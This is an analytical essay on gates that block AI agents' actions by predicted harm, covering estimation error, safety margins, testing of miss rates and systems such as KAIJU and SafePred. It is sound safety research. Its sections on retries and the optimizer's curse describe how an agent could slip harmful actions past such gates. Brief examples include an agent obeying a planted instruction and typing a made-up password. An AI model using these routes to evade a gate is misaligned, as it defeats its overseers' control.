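# How accurate must predictions of an AI agent's actions be to block the harmful ones?

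## What it means to gate an action on its predicted consequences

A predicted-impact gate estimates what an action will do before it runs and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Developers have begun to put such gates around AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions (running a command, editing a file, sending a message) and other software carries them out. Some of these actions can't be undone, so checking them afterwards may be too late. The idea is much older than AI agents. Database engineers, engineers of safety-critical software and users of the Ethereum blockchain all estimate what a program will do before they run it. Their experience is the best available evidence of how accurate such estimates can be and what happens when they are wrong.

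### The query governor

SQL Server, Microsoft's database system, has a gate of this kind. An administrator sets a limit, and the query governor refuses to run any query whose estimated cost exceeds it. The example in Microsoft's *Configure the query governor cost limit (server configuration option)* sets the limit at 120, so a query with an estimated cost of 119 runs and one estimated at 121 does not. The default is 0, which turns the governor off.

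The query optimizer, the component that selects how to carry out a query, calculates the cost from its estimates of processor time, memory and disk access. The cost is nominally measured in seconds on one specific hardware configuration, and Microsoft warns that it is only a relative measure and does not equal the time the query will take on the server running it. A limit of 120 therefore doesn't mean two minutes, and an administrator who wants to stop two-hour queries would have to find out by trial which cost tends to go with two hours.

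When the governor refuses a query, the user gets an error message with the estimated cost and the limit. Microsoft's advice, which EventTracker's *Event ID* reproduces, lists four remedies: make the query less demanding, refresh the statistics the optimizer uses, raise the limit, or switch the governor off. Refreshing the statistics is on the list because the estimate may be wrong. All four remedies are for queries the governor stopped. If the optimizer underestimates a query's cost and puts it below the limit, the query runs for however long it takes and produces no such message. An administrator who judges the governor by its error messages will therefore learn about queries it wrongly blocked but not about those it wrongly allowed.

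Changing the limit for the whole server takes an administrator's permission. But according to Microsoft's *SET QUERY_GOVERNOR_COST_LIMIT (Transact-SQL)*, any user can override it for the current connection with a single statement, which requires only membership in the "public" role. This is reasonable for a guard against careless queries, but poorly suited to restraining a program that might have a reason to get past it.

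### The same gate around an AI agent

Similar gates exist outside databases. Terraform builds cloud infrastructure from a written plan. *Terraform Testing*, a tutorial for the policy checker Open Policy Agent, presents a policy that scores each plan by adding up weighted creations, changes and deletions. Deleting an automatically scaling group of servers adds 100 to the score, creating one adds 10 and modifying one adds 1. The policy authorizes a plan only if its score is below 30, a limit the tutorial calls the "blast radius", and the plan doesn't change access permissions.

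In an AI agent the action is a tool call: the language model names a tool, such as a shell or a database client, and supplies the parameters. Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, describe a gate that stands between this proposal and its execution. Every call gets an integer impact score, 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. The gate compares the score with an intent ceiling that belongs to the task (0 for a routine scheduled job, 1 for a human operator, 2 for an explicit override) and with any cap that the operator's policy places on the particular tool. The call can run only if

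impact ≤ min(intent ceiling, tool cap).

Two further checks involve no estimate of size. The tool must be on an allowlist, and an external service must approve use of the particular resource. In Guerin and Guerin's example, a user asks the agent to delete the file /tmp/test.txt at intent 1. Deletion scores 2, which exceeds the intent of 1, so the tool never starts.

The score is a prediction even though the gate simulates nothing, because the tool's author judges the consequences of a call in advance, when writing the tool. The author can let the score depend on the call's parameters. For general-purpose tools such as a shell, that means matching the text of the command against patterns, which Guerin and Guerin count as a limitation of the system. A destructive command that fits none of the patterns could get a low score. Guerin and Guerin also note that the gate's safety properties depend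 on a correct implementation and have not been formally verified.

The scale is also coarse. The /tmp folder conventionally holds files that nobody needs to keep, so the deletion in the example was probably harmless. Deleting a company's customer records would also score 2, unless the author had written a rule to tell the cases apart. An operator who wants to allow the first deletion has to raise the ceiling to 2, and then only the tool caps and the external approval could block the second. KAIJU restricts control of the threshold much more than the query governor does. The language model cannot set the intent ceiling, because it would then be approving its own actions, and when the gate blocks a call, the model receives only a notice that the call failed.

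Other gates learn their estimates from data. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a world model, which predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and a proposed action. Their system uses the predicted state to compute two scores, one for immediate hazard and one for risk accumulated over the whole run. The gate blocks the action if the immediate score is high. Otherwise, it holds the action if a combined score is high and lets it pass if not. The second score is for cases like an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but the last one exposes confidential data.

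### Misses, false blocks and margins

Suppose the owner of a customer database decides that a gate must stop any action that would delete 10,000 or more records. The gate predicts how many records each action will delete and blocks the action if the prediction exceeds its threshold of 1,000.

A miss is a harmful action that the gate lets through because the estimate was too low, as when the gate predicts 800 deleted records and the action deletes 40,000. A false block is a harmless action that the gate stops because the estimate was too high, as when the gate predicts 5,000 deleted records and the action would have deleted 200.

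Database researchers measure the size of such mistakes by the q-error, the factor by which an estimate differs from the truth in either direction. A perfect estimate has a q-error of 1. *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?*, by Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, gives the example of a true count of 100 rows, for which estimates of 10 and 1,000 both have a q-error of 10. The miss above has a q-error of 50, and the false block has a q-error of 25. Ignoring direction makes sense for comparing estimators, but direction matters for a gate because only underestimates let harmful actions through.

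The tail of a distribution is its rare, extreme cases. Leis and colleagues tested the estimator in the database PostgreSQL on 629 selections of rows from single tables. The median q-error was 1.00 and the 95th percentile was 6.10, but the worst was 207. Someone who looked only at the median would think the estimator was close to perfect. Harms have a tail too. Of 10,000 deletions by an agent, perhaps 9,999 remove a few records each and one empties the table. The gate exists mainly to block that one deletion, so its average accuracy on the other 9,999 matters little unless it carries over to that one.

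The usual protection against underestimates is to set the threshold below the harm that must be stopped. The ratio of that harm to the threshold is the safety margin, here 10,000 divided by 1,000, or 10. With this margin, the gate still blocks a 10,000-record deletion if it predicts 1,500 records, but not if it predicts 900. However, it also blocks a correctly predicted deletion of 3,000 records, which the owner could have tolerated.

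A safety margin is based on the harm, whereas Lin and colleagues set their thresholds using only safe runs. For the hold threshold, they take the highest combined score in each safe run, sort these scores, and place the threshold so that only a chosen share of safe runs reaches it. With 99 safe runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold would be the 95th-lowest score. This method limits false blocks, at least on runs that resemble the sample, but it doesn't limit misses because the calculation includes no harmful runs.

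### Three kinds of estimate

"The predicted impact" can mean different things. For example, an agent might propose to delete all accounts in a 50,000-row table that have been inactive for a year.

A best guess is a typical or middle value, say 300 rows. If it is a median, the true number will be higher about half the time.

A quantile is a number that the true value stays below with a stated frequency. For example, if the 95% quantile is 2,000 rows, an action will affect fewer than 2,000 rows 95% of the time. The quantile doesn't show how far the other 5% of actions will exceed that number. An agent that takes 1,000 such actions a day would exceed its 95% quantile about 50 times a day, and any of those 50 actions could delete every row in the table.

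A sound upper bound is a number proved, under stated assumptions, to be at least as large as the true value. Here it is 50,000, because the command cannot delete more rows than the table holds. This assumes that deleting a row deletes nothing in other tables. If administrators have configured the database to delete linked rows in other tables too, the total loss could exceed 50,000 rows.

With a threshold of 1,000, the gate allows this deletion if it uses the best guess and blocks it if it uses either of the other figures. So a claim that a gate works at a given threshold means little unless the reader knows which kind of estimate the gate uses.

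Some worst-case estimates are not true upper bounds. Hamburg University of Technology's *Overview on Static Timing Analysis* describes estimating a program's longest running time by running it on representative inputs, taking the longest time measured and adding a safety margin of, for example, 20%. If the longest run took 50 milliseconds, the estimated worst case would be 60. This doesn't guarantee that the program will never take longer, because nobody knows whether the tested inputs included the slowest one.

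### What the older fields estimate, and why beforehand

In databases, the central quantity is cardinality, the number of rows that a step of a query produces. A query states what result the user wants, and the database's optimizer chooses how to get it. To find the actors who played in highly rated films from 2000 to 2005, it might start from the ratings, the dates or the cast lists, and a poor choice can be extremely slow. The optimizer uses row counts to avoid slow plans, so it needs them before the query runs. It estimates them from stored statistics and simplifying assumptions, often including the assumption that conditions are independent. *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025) mentions a search for cars whose model is Accord and whose make is Honda. Every Accord is a Honda, so the second condition excludes no further rows. If 10% of the cars are Hondas and 1% are Accords,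 an optimizer that assumes independence multiplies the two shares and expects 0.1% of the rows, a tenth of the true number.

Timing analysis deals with the worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest a program can take on given hardware over all inputs. The programs control physical things. Wilhelm, in *Static Timing Analysis of Hard Real-Time Systems*, gives the examples of a side airbag that must react in under 10 milliseconds and an aircraft controller that senses wing vibration every 5 milliseconds. A late answer may be as bad as none, so engineers use the WCET during development to check that all the tasks in a system will meet their deadlines. There are usually too many possible inputs and hardware states to test them all, and the longest measured time is generally shorter than the WCET. To get a guarantee, engineers therefore compute an upper bound from the program's code and a model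 of the processor. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, require this bound to be "safe", meaning that it never underestimates the WCET, and then to be as tight as possible.

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger whose participating computers also run small programs. It measures a transaction's computation in units of gas, and a plain transfer of its currency uses 21,000. Every transaction must carry a gas limit because, as *Gas and fees* on the Ethereum project's website explains, an accidental or hostile infinite loop could otherwise tie up the network. The sender therefore needs an estimate before sending. Someone who sets a limit of 50,000 for a plain transfer gets the unused 29,000 back, while a transfer with a limit of 20,000 fails, so it is much better to guess high than low. Wallet software can request an estimate without adding the transaction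 to the chain. In its documentation for Base, a network built on Ethereum, MetaMask's *eth_estimateGas* warns that the estimate may be significantly more than the gas the transaction actually uses. The network enforces the limit during execution, so a bad estimate cannot let a transaction exceed it.

### Three positions

People who build or study gates for AI agents could take three different positions on prediction. The first is that good statistical prediction is enough, because a forecast with a well-chosen threshold and margin will catch enough of the harm. Harm may appear only several steps after the action that led to it, and *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this delay as the motive for predictive guardrails before testing them critically. The second, stricter position is that only a sound upper bound can justify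 letting a potentially disastrous action run, since a forecast that is nearly always right may still be wrong about the disaster. The third is that the main safeguard must be runtime limits, which cap measured use or effect and stop an action while it runs, with prediction used to help with planning and as an early filter.

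## How estimation error turns into missed harm

How accurate an estimator must be depends on how far the gate's threshold is below the harm that the gate must stop. Errors by a factor of 3 hardly matter if the threshold is a thousandth of that harm, but if the threshold is just below it, the same errors let a large share of harmful actions through. A simple model of the errors quantifies this effect.

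### The chance of a miss

Suppose the estimate equals the true harm multiplied by a random factor, and the base-10 logarithm of that factor follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) centered on zero, with standard deviation s. The logarithm is −1 when the estimate is ten times too low and +1 when it is ten times too high. About two thirds of estimates are within a factor of 10^s of the truth, which is a factor of 2 for s = 0.3, about 3 for s = 0.5 and 10 for s = 1. *When Does q-error Predict Plan Regret?* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) uses the same model to simulate errors in databases. As a rough guide to scale, Leis and colleagues found that 32% of PostgreSQL's estimates for queries with two joins (steps that combine tables) were wrong by a factor of 10 or more, about what s = 1 would give.

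Now take an action whose true harm is k times the threshold. The gate misses it if the estimate is too low by a factor of k or more, which happens with probability

Φ(−log10(k) / s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For k = 10 and s = 0.5, a miss takes an error two standard deviations below the center, and 2.3% of errors are that low or lower.

| Spread s | Median q-error | Misses at 2 times the threshold | At 10 times | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
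|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 16% | 0.04% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 27% | 2.3% | 0.003% | under 0.001% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 38% | 16% | 2.3% | 0.13% |

In the customer database from the previous section, where the threshold is 1,000 records, a gate with s = 1 would miss about one in six deletions of 10,000 records.

The model also depends on estimates being too low as often as they are too high. If they are typically too low by some factor, the safety margin shrinks by that factor. With s = 0.5, a typical underestimate by a factor of 3 raises the miss rate at ten times the threshold from 2.3% to about 15%. The q-error doesn't reveal this bias because it treats overestimates and underestimates alike. *Cardinality Estimation in DBMS* (2021), a benchmark study of row-count estimators, also criticizes the q-error for this. Leis and colleagues found that databases tend to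 underestimate row counts for queries with several joins.

### What a safety margin costs

Suppose the owner of the customer database wants the gate to miss at most 1 in 10,000 of the deletions that remove 10,000 records. In a normal distribution, 1 in 10,000 values lies more than 3.72 standard deviations below the center, so the safety margin has to be 10^(3.72 × s). For s = 1, the margin is about 5,200, which puts the threshold at about two records. The gate then also blocks about 39% of single-record deletions, because an overestimate by a factor of 1.9 pushes them over the threshold. An agent that deletes 1,000 single records a day would have about 390 of those deletions wrongly blocked, and few owners would leave such a gate on.

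With s = 0.3, the margin is only about 13 and the threshold is about 770 records. The gate blocks almost no single-record deletions and only about 1 in 600 deletions of 100 records. The margin changes so much with s because s is in the exponent. Doubling s squares the margin, from 72 at s = 0.5 to 5,200 at s = 1.

The same calculation gives the accuracy that a gate needs. Suppose the owner wants to miss at most 1 in 10,000 actions of harm H and block at most 1 in 100 ordinary actions of harm H/R. The gap between the two harms, log10(R), must then be at least 3.72 standard deviations for the misses plus 2.33 for the false blocks, so s can be at most log10(R)/6.05. If ordinary actions do 10,000 times less harm than the ones to stop, s can be as high as 0.66, which is a typical error of a factor of 4.6. If they do 100 times less harm, the typical error can be at most about a factor of 2, and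 if they do 10 times less, about 1.5. A gate can therefore use crude estimates when disasters do far more harm than everyday work, as long as the errors are normally distributed.

### When large errors are more common than the bell curve predicts

That condition is hard to check. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 depends on errors almost four standard deviations from the center, and only about one in ten tests of 1,000 actions would contain even one error that large. The test results can therefore fit a bell curve closely and still provide almost no evidence about how often such errors occur.

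The bell curve could also plausibly be wrong. Suppose the estimator fails altogether on 1 in 1,000 harmful actions. For example, the agent might delete data through a script that the estimator can't interpret, so the action gets a score near zero however much data it deletes. If s is 0.5 for all other actions, the median q-error is still about 2.2. But the miss rate no longer falls below 0.1%, whether the harm is a hundred times the threshold or a million times. Lowering the threshold barely helps, and the owner's target of 1 in 10,000 is out of reach.

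The damage that such failures do depends on how common very harmful proposals are. Suppose the agent proposes actions of harm h with a density that falls as h^(−1−b), and the gate misses them with a probability that falls as h^(−a). The exponent b is the tail index of the harms: when harm grows tenfold, proposals at least that harmful become 10^b times rarer. To get the expected loss, multiply the harm by how often the agent proposes it and by how often the gate misses it,

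h × h^(−1−b) × h^(−a) = h^(−(a+b)),

and add this up over all large h. The sum is finite only if a + b exceeds 1.

To see why, we can divide the harms into bands, from 1,000 to 10,000 records, from 10,000 to 100,000, and so on. If a + b is above 1, each band adds less to the expected loss than the band below it. If a + b equals 1, every band adds the same amount. If it is below 1, each band adds more than the last, and most of the expected loss comes from the largest possible disasters. An estimator's average accuracy is a poor guide to a, which measures how fast misses become rarer as harm grows, because a depends on a handful of enormous actions.

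Some real losses have tails heavy enough for this to matter. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports tail indices between 0.7 and 1.2 for banks' operational losses and between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also finds indices below 1 in most business sectors, using cyber events from 2008 to 2020. If an agent's harmful proposals had b = 0.6, a would have to exceed 0.4, so the miss rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 2.5 each time the harm grew tenfold. Normal errors easily meet this condition. At s = 1, for example, the miss rate falls by a factor of 7 between 10 and 100 times the threshold, and by a factor of 17 over the next tenfold increase. In a blind spot, the miss rate doesn't fall as the harm grows, so a is zero and the condition isn't met.

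It isn't clear that harms from AI agents follow such a distribution. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that their losses could become heavy-tailed if little is done about rare disasters, but this is much weaker evidence than a measurement. Real losses also can't be infinite, since a customer table, for example, has a limited number of rows. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that no dataset can establish an infinite mean, and that modelers can cut the distribution off at some level. With a cutoff the expected loss is finite, but if a + b is below 1 it depends heavily on where the cutoff is. For a + b = 0.7, raising the cutoff a thousandfold makes the expected loss about eight times larger.

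### Many proposals

A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 applies to each harmful proposal separately. Over 10,000 harmful proposals with independent errors, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. An agent that makes one harmful proposal a day would take 27 years to make 10,000, but a fleet of 1,000 such agents would take ten days. To keep the chance of any miss to 1% over 10,000 proposals, the owner needs a miss rate of about 1 in a million. This raises the margin only from 13 to 27 at s = 0.3, but from 5,200 to about 57,000 at s = 1.

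Some harms take several steps, and the agent has to get each of them past the gate. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies such chains in tests of dangerous capabilities and finds that the agent's chance of finishing depends heavily on how much progress a failed attempt erases. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of completing k steps within B attempts is roughly B × p^k, where p is the small chance of success at each step. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, the chance is roughly (Bp)^k / k!. For two steps, 20 attempts and a miss rate of 1%, the exact chance is about 0.2% if the agent starts over after each failure and 1.7% if it keeps its progress. The higher figure probably applies to a gate, because a blocked action usually leaves the agent's earlier work in place.

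Both formulas require more than a low average miss rate. Suppose the estimator always overlooks a certain type of file, and 1% of tasks involve that type. The average miss rate is 1%, but in those tasks both steps pass at the first attempt. The chance of completing the chain in two attempts is therefore 1%, which is 100 times the 0.01% expected if misses were independent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a similar example to show that their guarantee needs a cap on p after every possible history.

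### Showing that misses are rare

Showing with 95% confidence that a gate misses no more than 1 in 10,000 harmful actions takes about 30,000 independent harmful test cases without a miss. This is because, if the true miss rate were p, the chance of seeing no misses in n tests would be (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% at about n = 3/p. If the test plan allows for one miss, it takes about 47,000 cases. If the developer repairs the gate after a miss, the earlier results don't measure the repaired gate's miss rate.

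*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 prompts with no harmful output. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, is big enough for that but too small to rule out a rate of 0.5%. Kaur audited eight test suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

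Gates are probably harder to test than chatbots. Every test case has to be an action that would do harm H or more, and someone has to establish that harm, presumably by running the action on a copy of the system. The cases also have to be different enough to count as independent, since 30,000 variants of one deletion command are closer to one test than to 30,000.

Targeted tests may need far fewer trials. In an illustration with invented rates, Kaur considers a procedure that draws out harm from 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One trial of this procedure that finds no harm provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean ordinary prompts when the harm rate in question is 1 in 1,000. For a gate, this favors deliberately searching for types of action that the estimator gets wrong. But a tester rarely knows those two percentages for a given search, and a clean result is hard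 to interpret without them.

Testers also tend to check results as they come in and stop once the results look good, which invalidates a calculation for a fixed number of tests. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next session will contain a type of failure not seen in any earlier session. The bound holds no matter when the tester stops. This is close to what an owner worried about blind spots wants to know, but the bound treats all unseen failures alike, and a figure of 1 in 1,000 is little comfort if one of them empties the database. The basic method also assumes that test tasks come from the same distribution as those in actual use, though the paper extends it to known differences between the two.

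### Retries

The figures above assume that the gate's earlier decisions don't affect what the agent proposes. But an agent may revise a blocked action and resubmit it, even without bad intent, since agents routinely rewrite commands until one works. Suppose the miss rate is 2.3% and each revision is as harmful as the original but gets a new, independent estimation error. The chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 1 − 0.977^20, or about 37%. To bring this down to 2.3% at s = 0.5, the owner would have to raise the margin from 10 to about 33. Limiting retries also helps, since the chance is only 6.7% with three tries. KAIJU tells the model only that its call failed, which makes it harder to tailor revisions to the gate but doesn't stop an agent from trying many versions blindly.

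Correlated errors make retries less effective. If the estimator makes exactly the same error on every version, 20 tries are no better than one, and the chance of a miss stays at 2.3%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 20%.

Some evidence about correlated errors comes from studies of language models that judge other models' answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges, and that a judge that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. More accurate models also seem to share more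 of their errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). These studies mostly compare different judges on the same answer, so they are only indirect evidence about how one gate's errors correlate across revised versions of an action.

Adding a second gate helps less when its errors are correlated with the first gate's. Two independent gates that each miss 2.3% of harmful actions would both miss only 0.05%, but with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, they would both miss about 0.4%. Adding more gates may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

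Retries do the most damage on tasks for which harmless solutions are rare. Iyengar's formula for repeated attempts at a problem carries over to a gate. Let p be the share of the agent's proposals that are harmless, t the chance that the gate allows a harmless proposal, and f the chance that it allows a harmful one. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, the action that passes is harmful with probability

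f(1 − p) / (tp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose a gate passes 90% of harmless actions (t) and 2.3% of harmful ones (f). If half of the proposed actions are harmless, about 2.5% of those that pass are harmful. If only 1 in 100 is harmless, about 72% of those that pass are harmful, even though the gate's error rates haven't changed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl et al., 2024) reports a similar pattern in models that rewrite a program until it passes a set of tests. Easy tasks need few attempts, so the later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to have a hidden bug.

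### The optimizer's curse

An agent can also draft several actions and submit only the one with the lowest predicted harm. If it drafts 20 equally harmful actions with independent errors, the lowest score has the same 37% chance of falling below the threshold. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general effect, which is that people who choose the option with the best estimate get a worse result than estimated, on average. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because the chosen option's estimate tends to have erred in its favor.

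A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), applied to harm, shows that if estimates are unbiased, the action with the lowest estimate does at least as much harm on average as estimated. Call that action A, and let B be the action that is truly least harmful. A does at least as much harm as B, and A's estimate is no higher than B's, so A's true harm minus its estimate is at least as large as the same difference for B. For B this difference averages zero, because B's estimate is unbiased and played no part in the choice of B. For A it must therefore average zero or more.

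Smith and Winkler calculate an expected disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options with independent normal errors, and 1.54 for ten. At s = 1, the lowest of ten harm estimates would thus typically be too low by a factor of about 35, and at s = 0.5 by about 6. The effect is weaker if the options' true values differ. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007 from 0.22 because of an error in their simulation. Positive correlation between the errors also weakens the effect, as it does for retries.

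Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate skeptically, by moving it toward what one would have expected without it. In their Bayesian model, this removes the bias completely. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. This seems a serious objection for a gate, because the correction depends on how often agents propose disastrous actions, which is what the gate has the least data on.

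Selection is also far more harmful when errors have heavy tails. With normal errors, the disappointment grows slowly, from 0.85 to 1.54 standard deviations as the number of options goes from three to ten. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the gap between a measure and the real goal is normally distributed, maximizing the measure weakens the correlation between them only very slowly. If the gap follows a power law, the correlation can become negative. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a related theorem for options whose score is their true value plus an independent error. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value a sufficiently lighter one, options with extremely high scores are on average no better than a random option. Similarly, an agent that searched a huge number of drafts for the lowest predicted harm could end up with one that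 scores low because the estimator failed on it.

### How accurate a query optimizer has to be

Moerkotte, Neumann and Steidl (2009) proved in *Preventing bad plans by bounding the impact of cardinality estimation errors* that if a database query optimizer's size estimates have a q-error of at most q, the plan it chooses costs at most q^4 times as much as the best plan. The limit must hold for every intermediate result whose size the optimizer estimates, so a low average q-error isn't enough.

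This argument shows how a fourth power can arise. Suppose first that a plan's cost is the sum of the sizes of its intermediate results. If every size estimate is within a factor of q of the truth, so is every plan's estimated cost. The optimizer may then underestimate a bad plan's cost and overestimate the best plan's cost, each by a factor of q, so the plan it chooses can cost up to q^2 times as much as the best one. If costs can grow with the product of two sizes, each cost estimate can be off by a factor of q^2, and the chosen plan can cost up to q^4 times as much as the best one.

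This guarantee is useful for small errors. A q-error of at most 2 limits the loss to a factor of 16, but a q-error of 10 raises the limit to 10,000. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru quote the database researcher Jayant Haritsa's verdict that the bound is impractically large when errors are significant. In their own experiments, on a benchmark where the estimators' median q-errors ranged from 2 to about 100,000, a query's q-error had a correlation of only 0.05 with how much worse its plan was than the best one. The correlation was 0.54 for a measure that ignores the estimates and averages how bad the query's alternative plans are. The loss from a wrong choice therefore depended much more on the available alternatives than on the size of the error.

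A gate has a similar guarantee. If the q-error never exceeds q, a threshold just under H/q blocks every action of harm H or more and never blocks one whose harm is comfortably below H/q^2. For the customer database, with H at 10,000 records and q at 10, the threshold is about 1,000 records, and deletions of fewer than about 100 always pass. The guarantee holds even if errors don't follow a bell curve, but q must be a true maximum, and the 207 that Leis and colleagues measured for PostgreSQL was only the worst case in their sample. Even if 207 were the true maximum, the threshold would be about 48 records, and the gate could block the deletion of a single record.

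## The case that good statistical predictions are enough

Most developers of guards for AI agents don't know the maximum error of their estimates, so they can't offer a guarantee based on it. They rely instead on forecasts that are usually right. Their main argument is that some harm appears only several steps after the action that caused it.

### Harm that comes later

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to set up Python for a software project. To get the project running, the agent changes the version of Python that the operating system uses. Package managers and important services depend on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system. A check that considers only the current screen and the proposed action would probably let the change through, because it looks like a fix.

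After one such accident, an operator could write a rule against replacing the system's Python. Other cases are harder to cover with rules. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up software for computing a video game's lighting on the graphics card. Later, while preparing to train an AI model on the same machine, the agent plans to install a newer graphics driver. Installing a driver is routine, but this one no longer supports a library that the lighting software needs. To block the installation in time, a guard needs a record of the earlier task and has to predict how the driver will affect the lighting software.

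The argument doesn't require very accurate forecasts. Letting an action run without a forecast amounts to predicting that it will be harmless. A guard that recognizes 80% of the delayed harms that other checks overlook can prevent those incidents, though it will also block some harmless actions. Engineers accept fallible forecasts elsewhere for similar reasons. For example, Amazon's Redshift data warehouse uses predicted run times to schedule queries. Chen and colleagues want predictive guards to work alongside checks on single actions, and they acknowledge that overly optimistic predictions may fail to prevent long-term harm. The argument is weakest if the 20% it misses includes the largest disasters, because the guard could then prevent most incidents but little of the damage.

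### SafePred, step by step

SafePred guards agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. Before the agent starts, a language model extracts rules from the operator's safety documents, merges duplicates and adds a general rule that actions must serve the task. Whenever the agent proposes an action, a language model acting as the world model receives

- a text description of the current screen,
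- the proposed action,
- the user's task,
- the safety rules,
- the most recent steps (up to seven in the experiments), and
- the agent's current plan.

The world model writes two predictions in ordinary language. The short-term prediction describes what will change on the screen, and the long-term one describes the effect on the task, such as whether the action brings it closer to completion or creates an obstacle the agent can't undo. The world model doesn't simulate later steps one by one, because Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable when screens change and attackers can plant text at any stage.

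Next, the world model lists the rules that the predicted consequences would violate. A fixed formula turns the list into a risk score r, and the action can run only if r is at or below a threshold τ chosen in advance. In one published example, the agent was about to follow an instruction, planted in on-screen text, to abandon its task. The world model listed two violated rules, and the risk score was 0.8.

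If no proposed action passes, SafePred sends the agent a warning that describes what would go wrong. The agent then revises its plan and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. In another example, the agent was about to type a made-up password into an administrator prompt, but after the warning it waited for the user to enter the real one. KAIJU returns only a notice that the model's call failed. SafePred's explanations help the agent finish its work, but they also show it what kind of proposal gets a low score, which could make retries more dangerous.

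### What SafePred's results measure

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and WASP, which tests web agents against planted instructions. The agent was based on GPT-4o, and the world model was Qwen3-Max. One of the baselines was HarmonyGuard, which checks actions against rules and gives feedback but doesn't predict consequences.

| Guard | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
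|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The gains in completed tasks are impressive, but the table provides little evidence about delayed harm. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involve long-term risk. The agent broke the rules in three of these when unguarded, three with HarmonyGuard and none with SafePred. It also broke none with the general safety prompt, but then completed only one of the 44 tasks. The paper lists a 35% completion rate for SafePred on these tasks, but this appears to be the figure for all 100. Subtracting the completed short-term tasks leaves 11 of 44, compared with 10 for the unguarded agent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations.

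These figures also don't give a miss rate, because an agent often follows the rules without any guard. In a separate test, SafePred labeled recorded WASP steps as safe or unsafe. It was right 90.6% of the time and flagged 4.5% of the safe steps. Calculating the miss rate also requires the share of steps that were unsafe, which the paper doesn't report. If half were unsafe, SafePred missed about 14% of them, and if a tenth were, it missed more than half. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a safety classifier that makes no forecast, was right 89.4% of the time and flagged 2.5% of the safe steps.

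SafePred also roughly tripled average latency and nearly doubled the number of tokens (units of text) processed. A much smaller world model, trained on the answers of larger ones, reached 94% compliance on OS-Harm. But its training examples also came from OS-Harm, so that figure may overstate how well it would do elsewhere.

### Training a model to forecast risk

SafePred mostly uses general-purpose language models. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model specifically for agents that operate phones. Given a screenshot and a proposed action, the model describes the next screen, labels the action safe or unsafe and gives a reason. It learned to predict screens and recognize risk at the same time, from 148,000 examples.

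Predicting screens well is not enough to recognize danger. Yu and colleagues compared SeerGuard's model with one built on the same base but trained only to predict what happens next. The prediction-only model answered 71% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly but recognized only 51% of the unsafe sessions in MobileRisk, a set of 102 unsafe and 102 safe phone sessions. SeerGuard's model answered 76% of the questions correctly and recognized 79% of the unsafe sessions. It missed 21 unsafe sessions and flagged about 41 safe ones. This task was easier than a gate's because the model had each full session as input.

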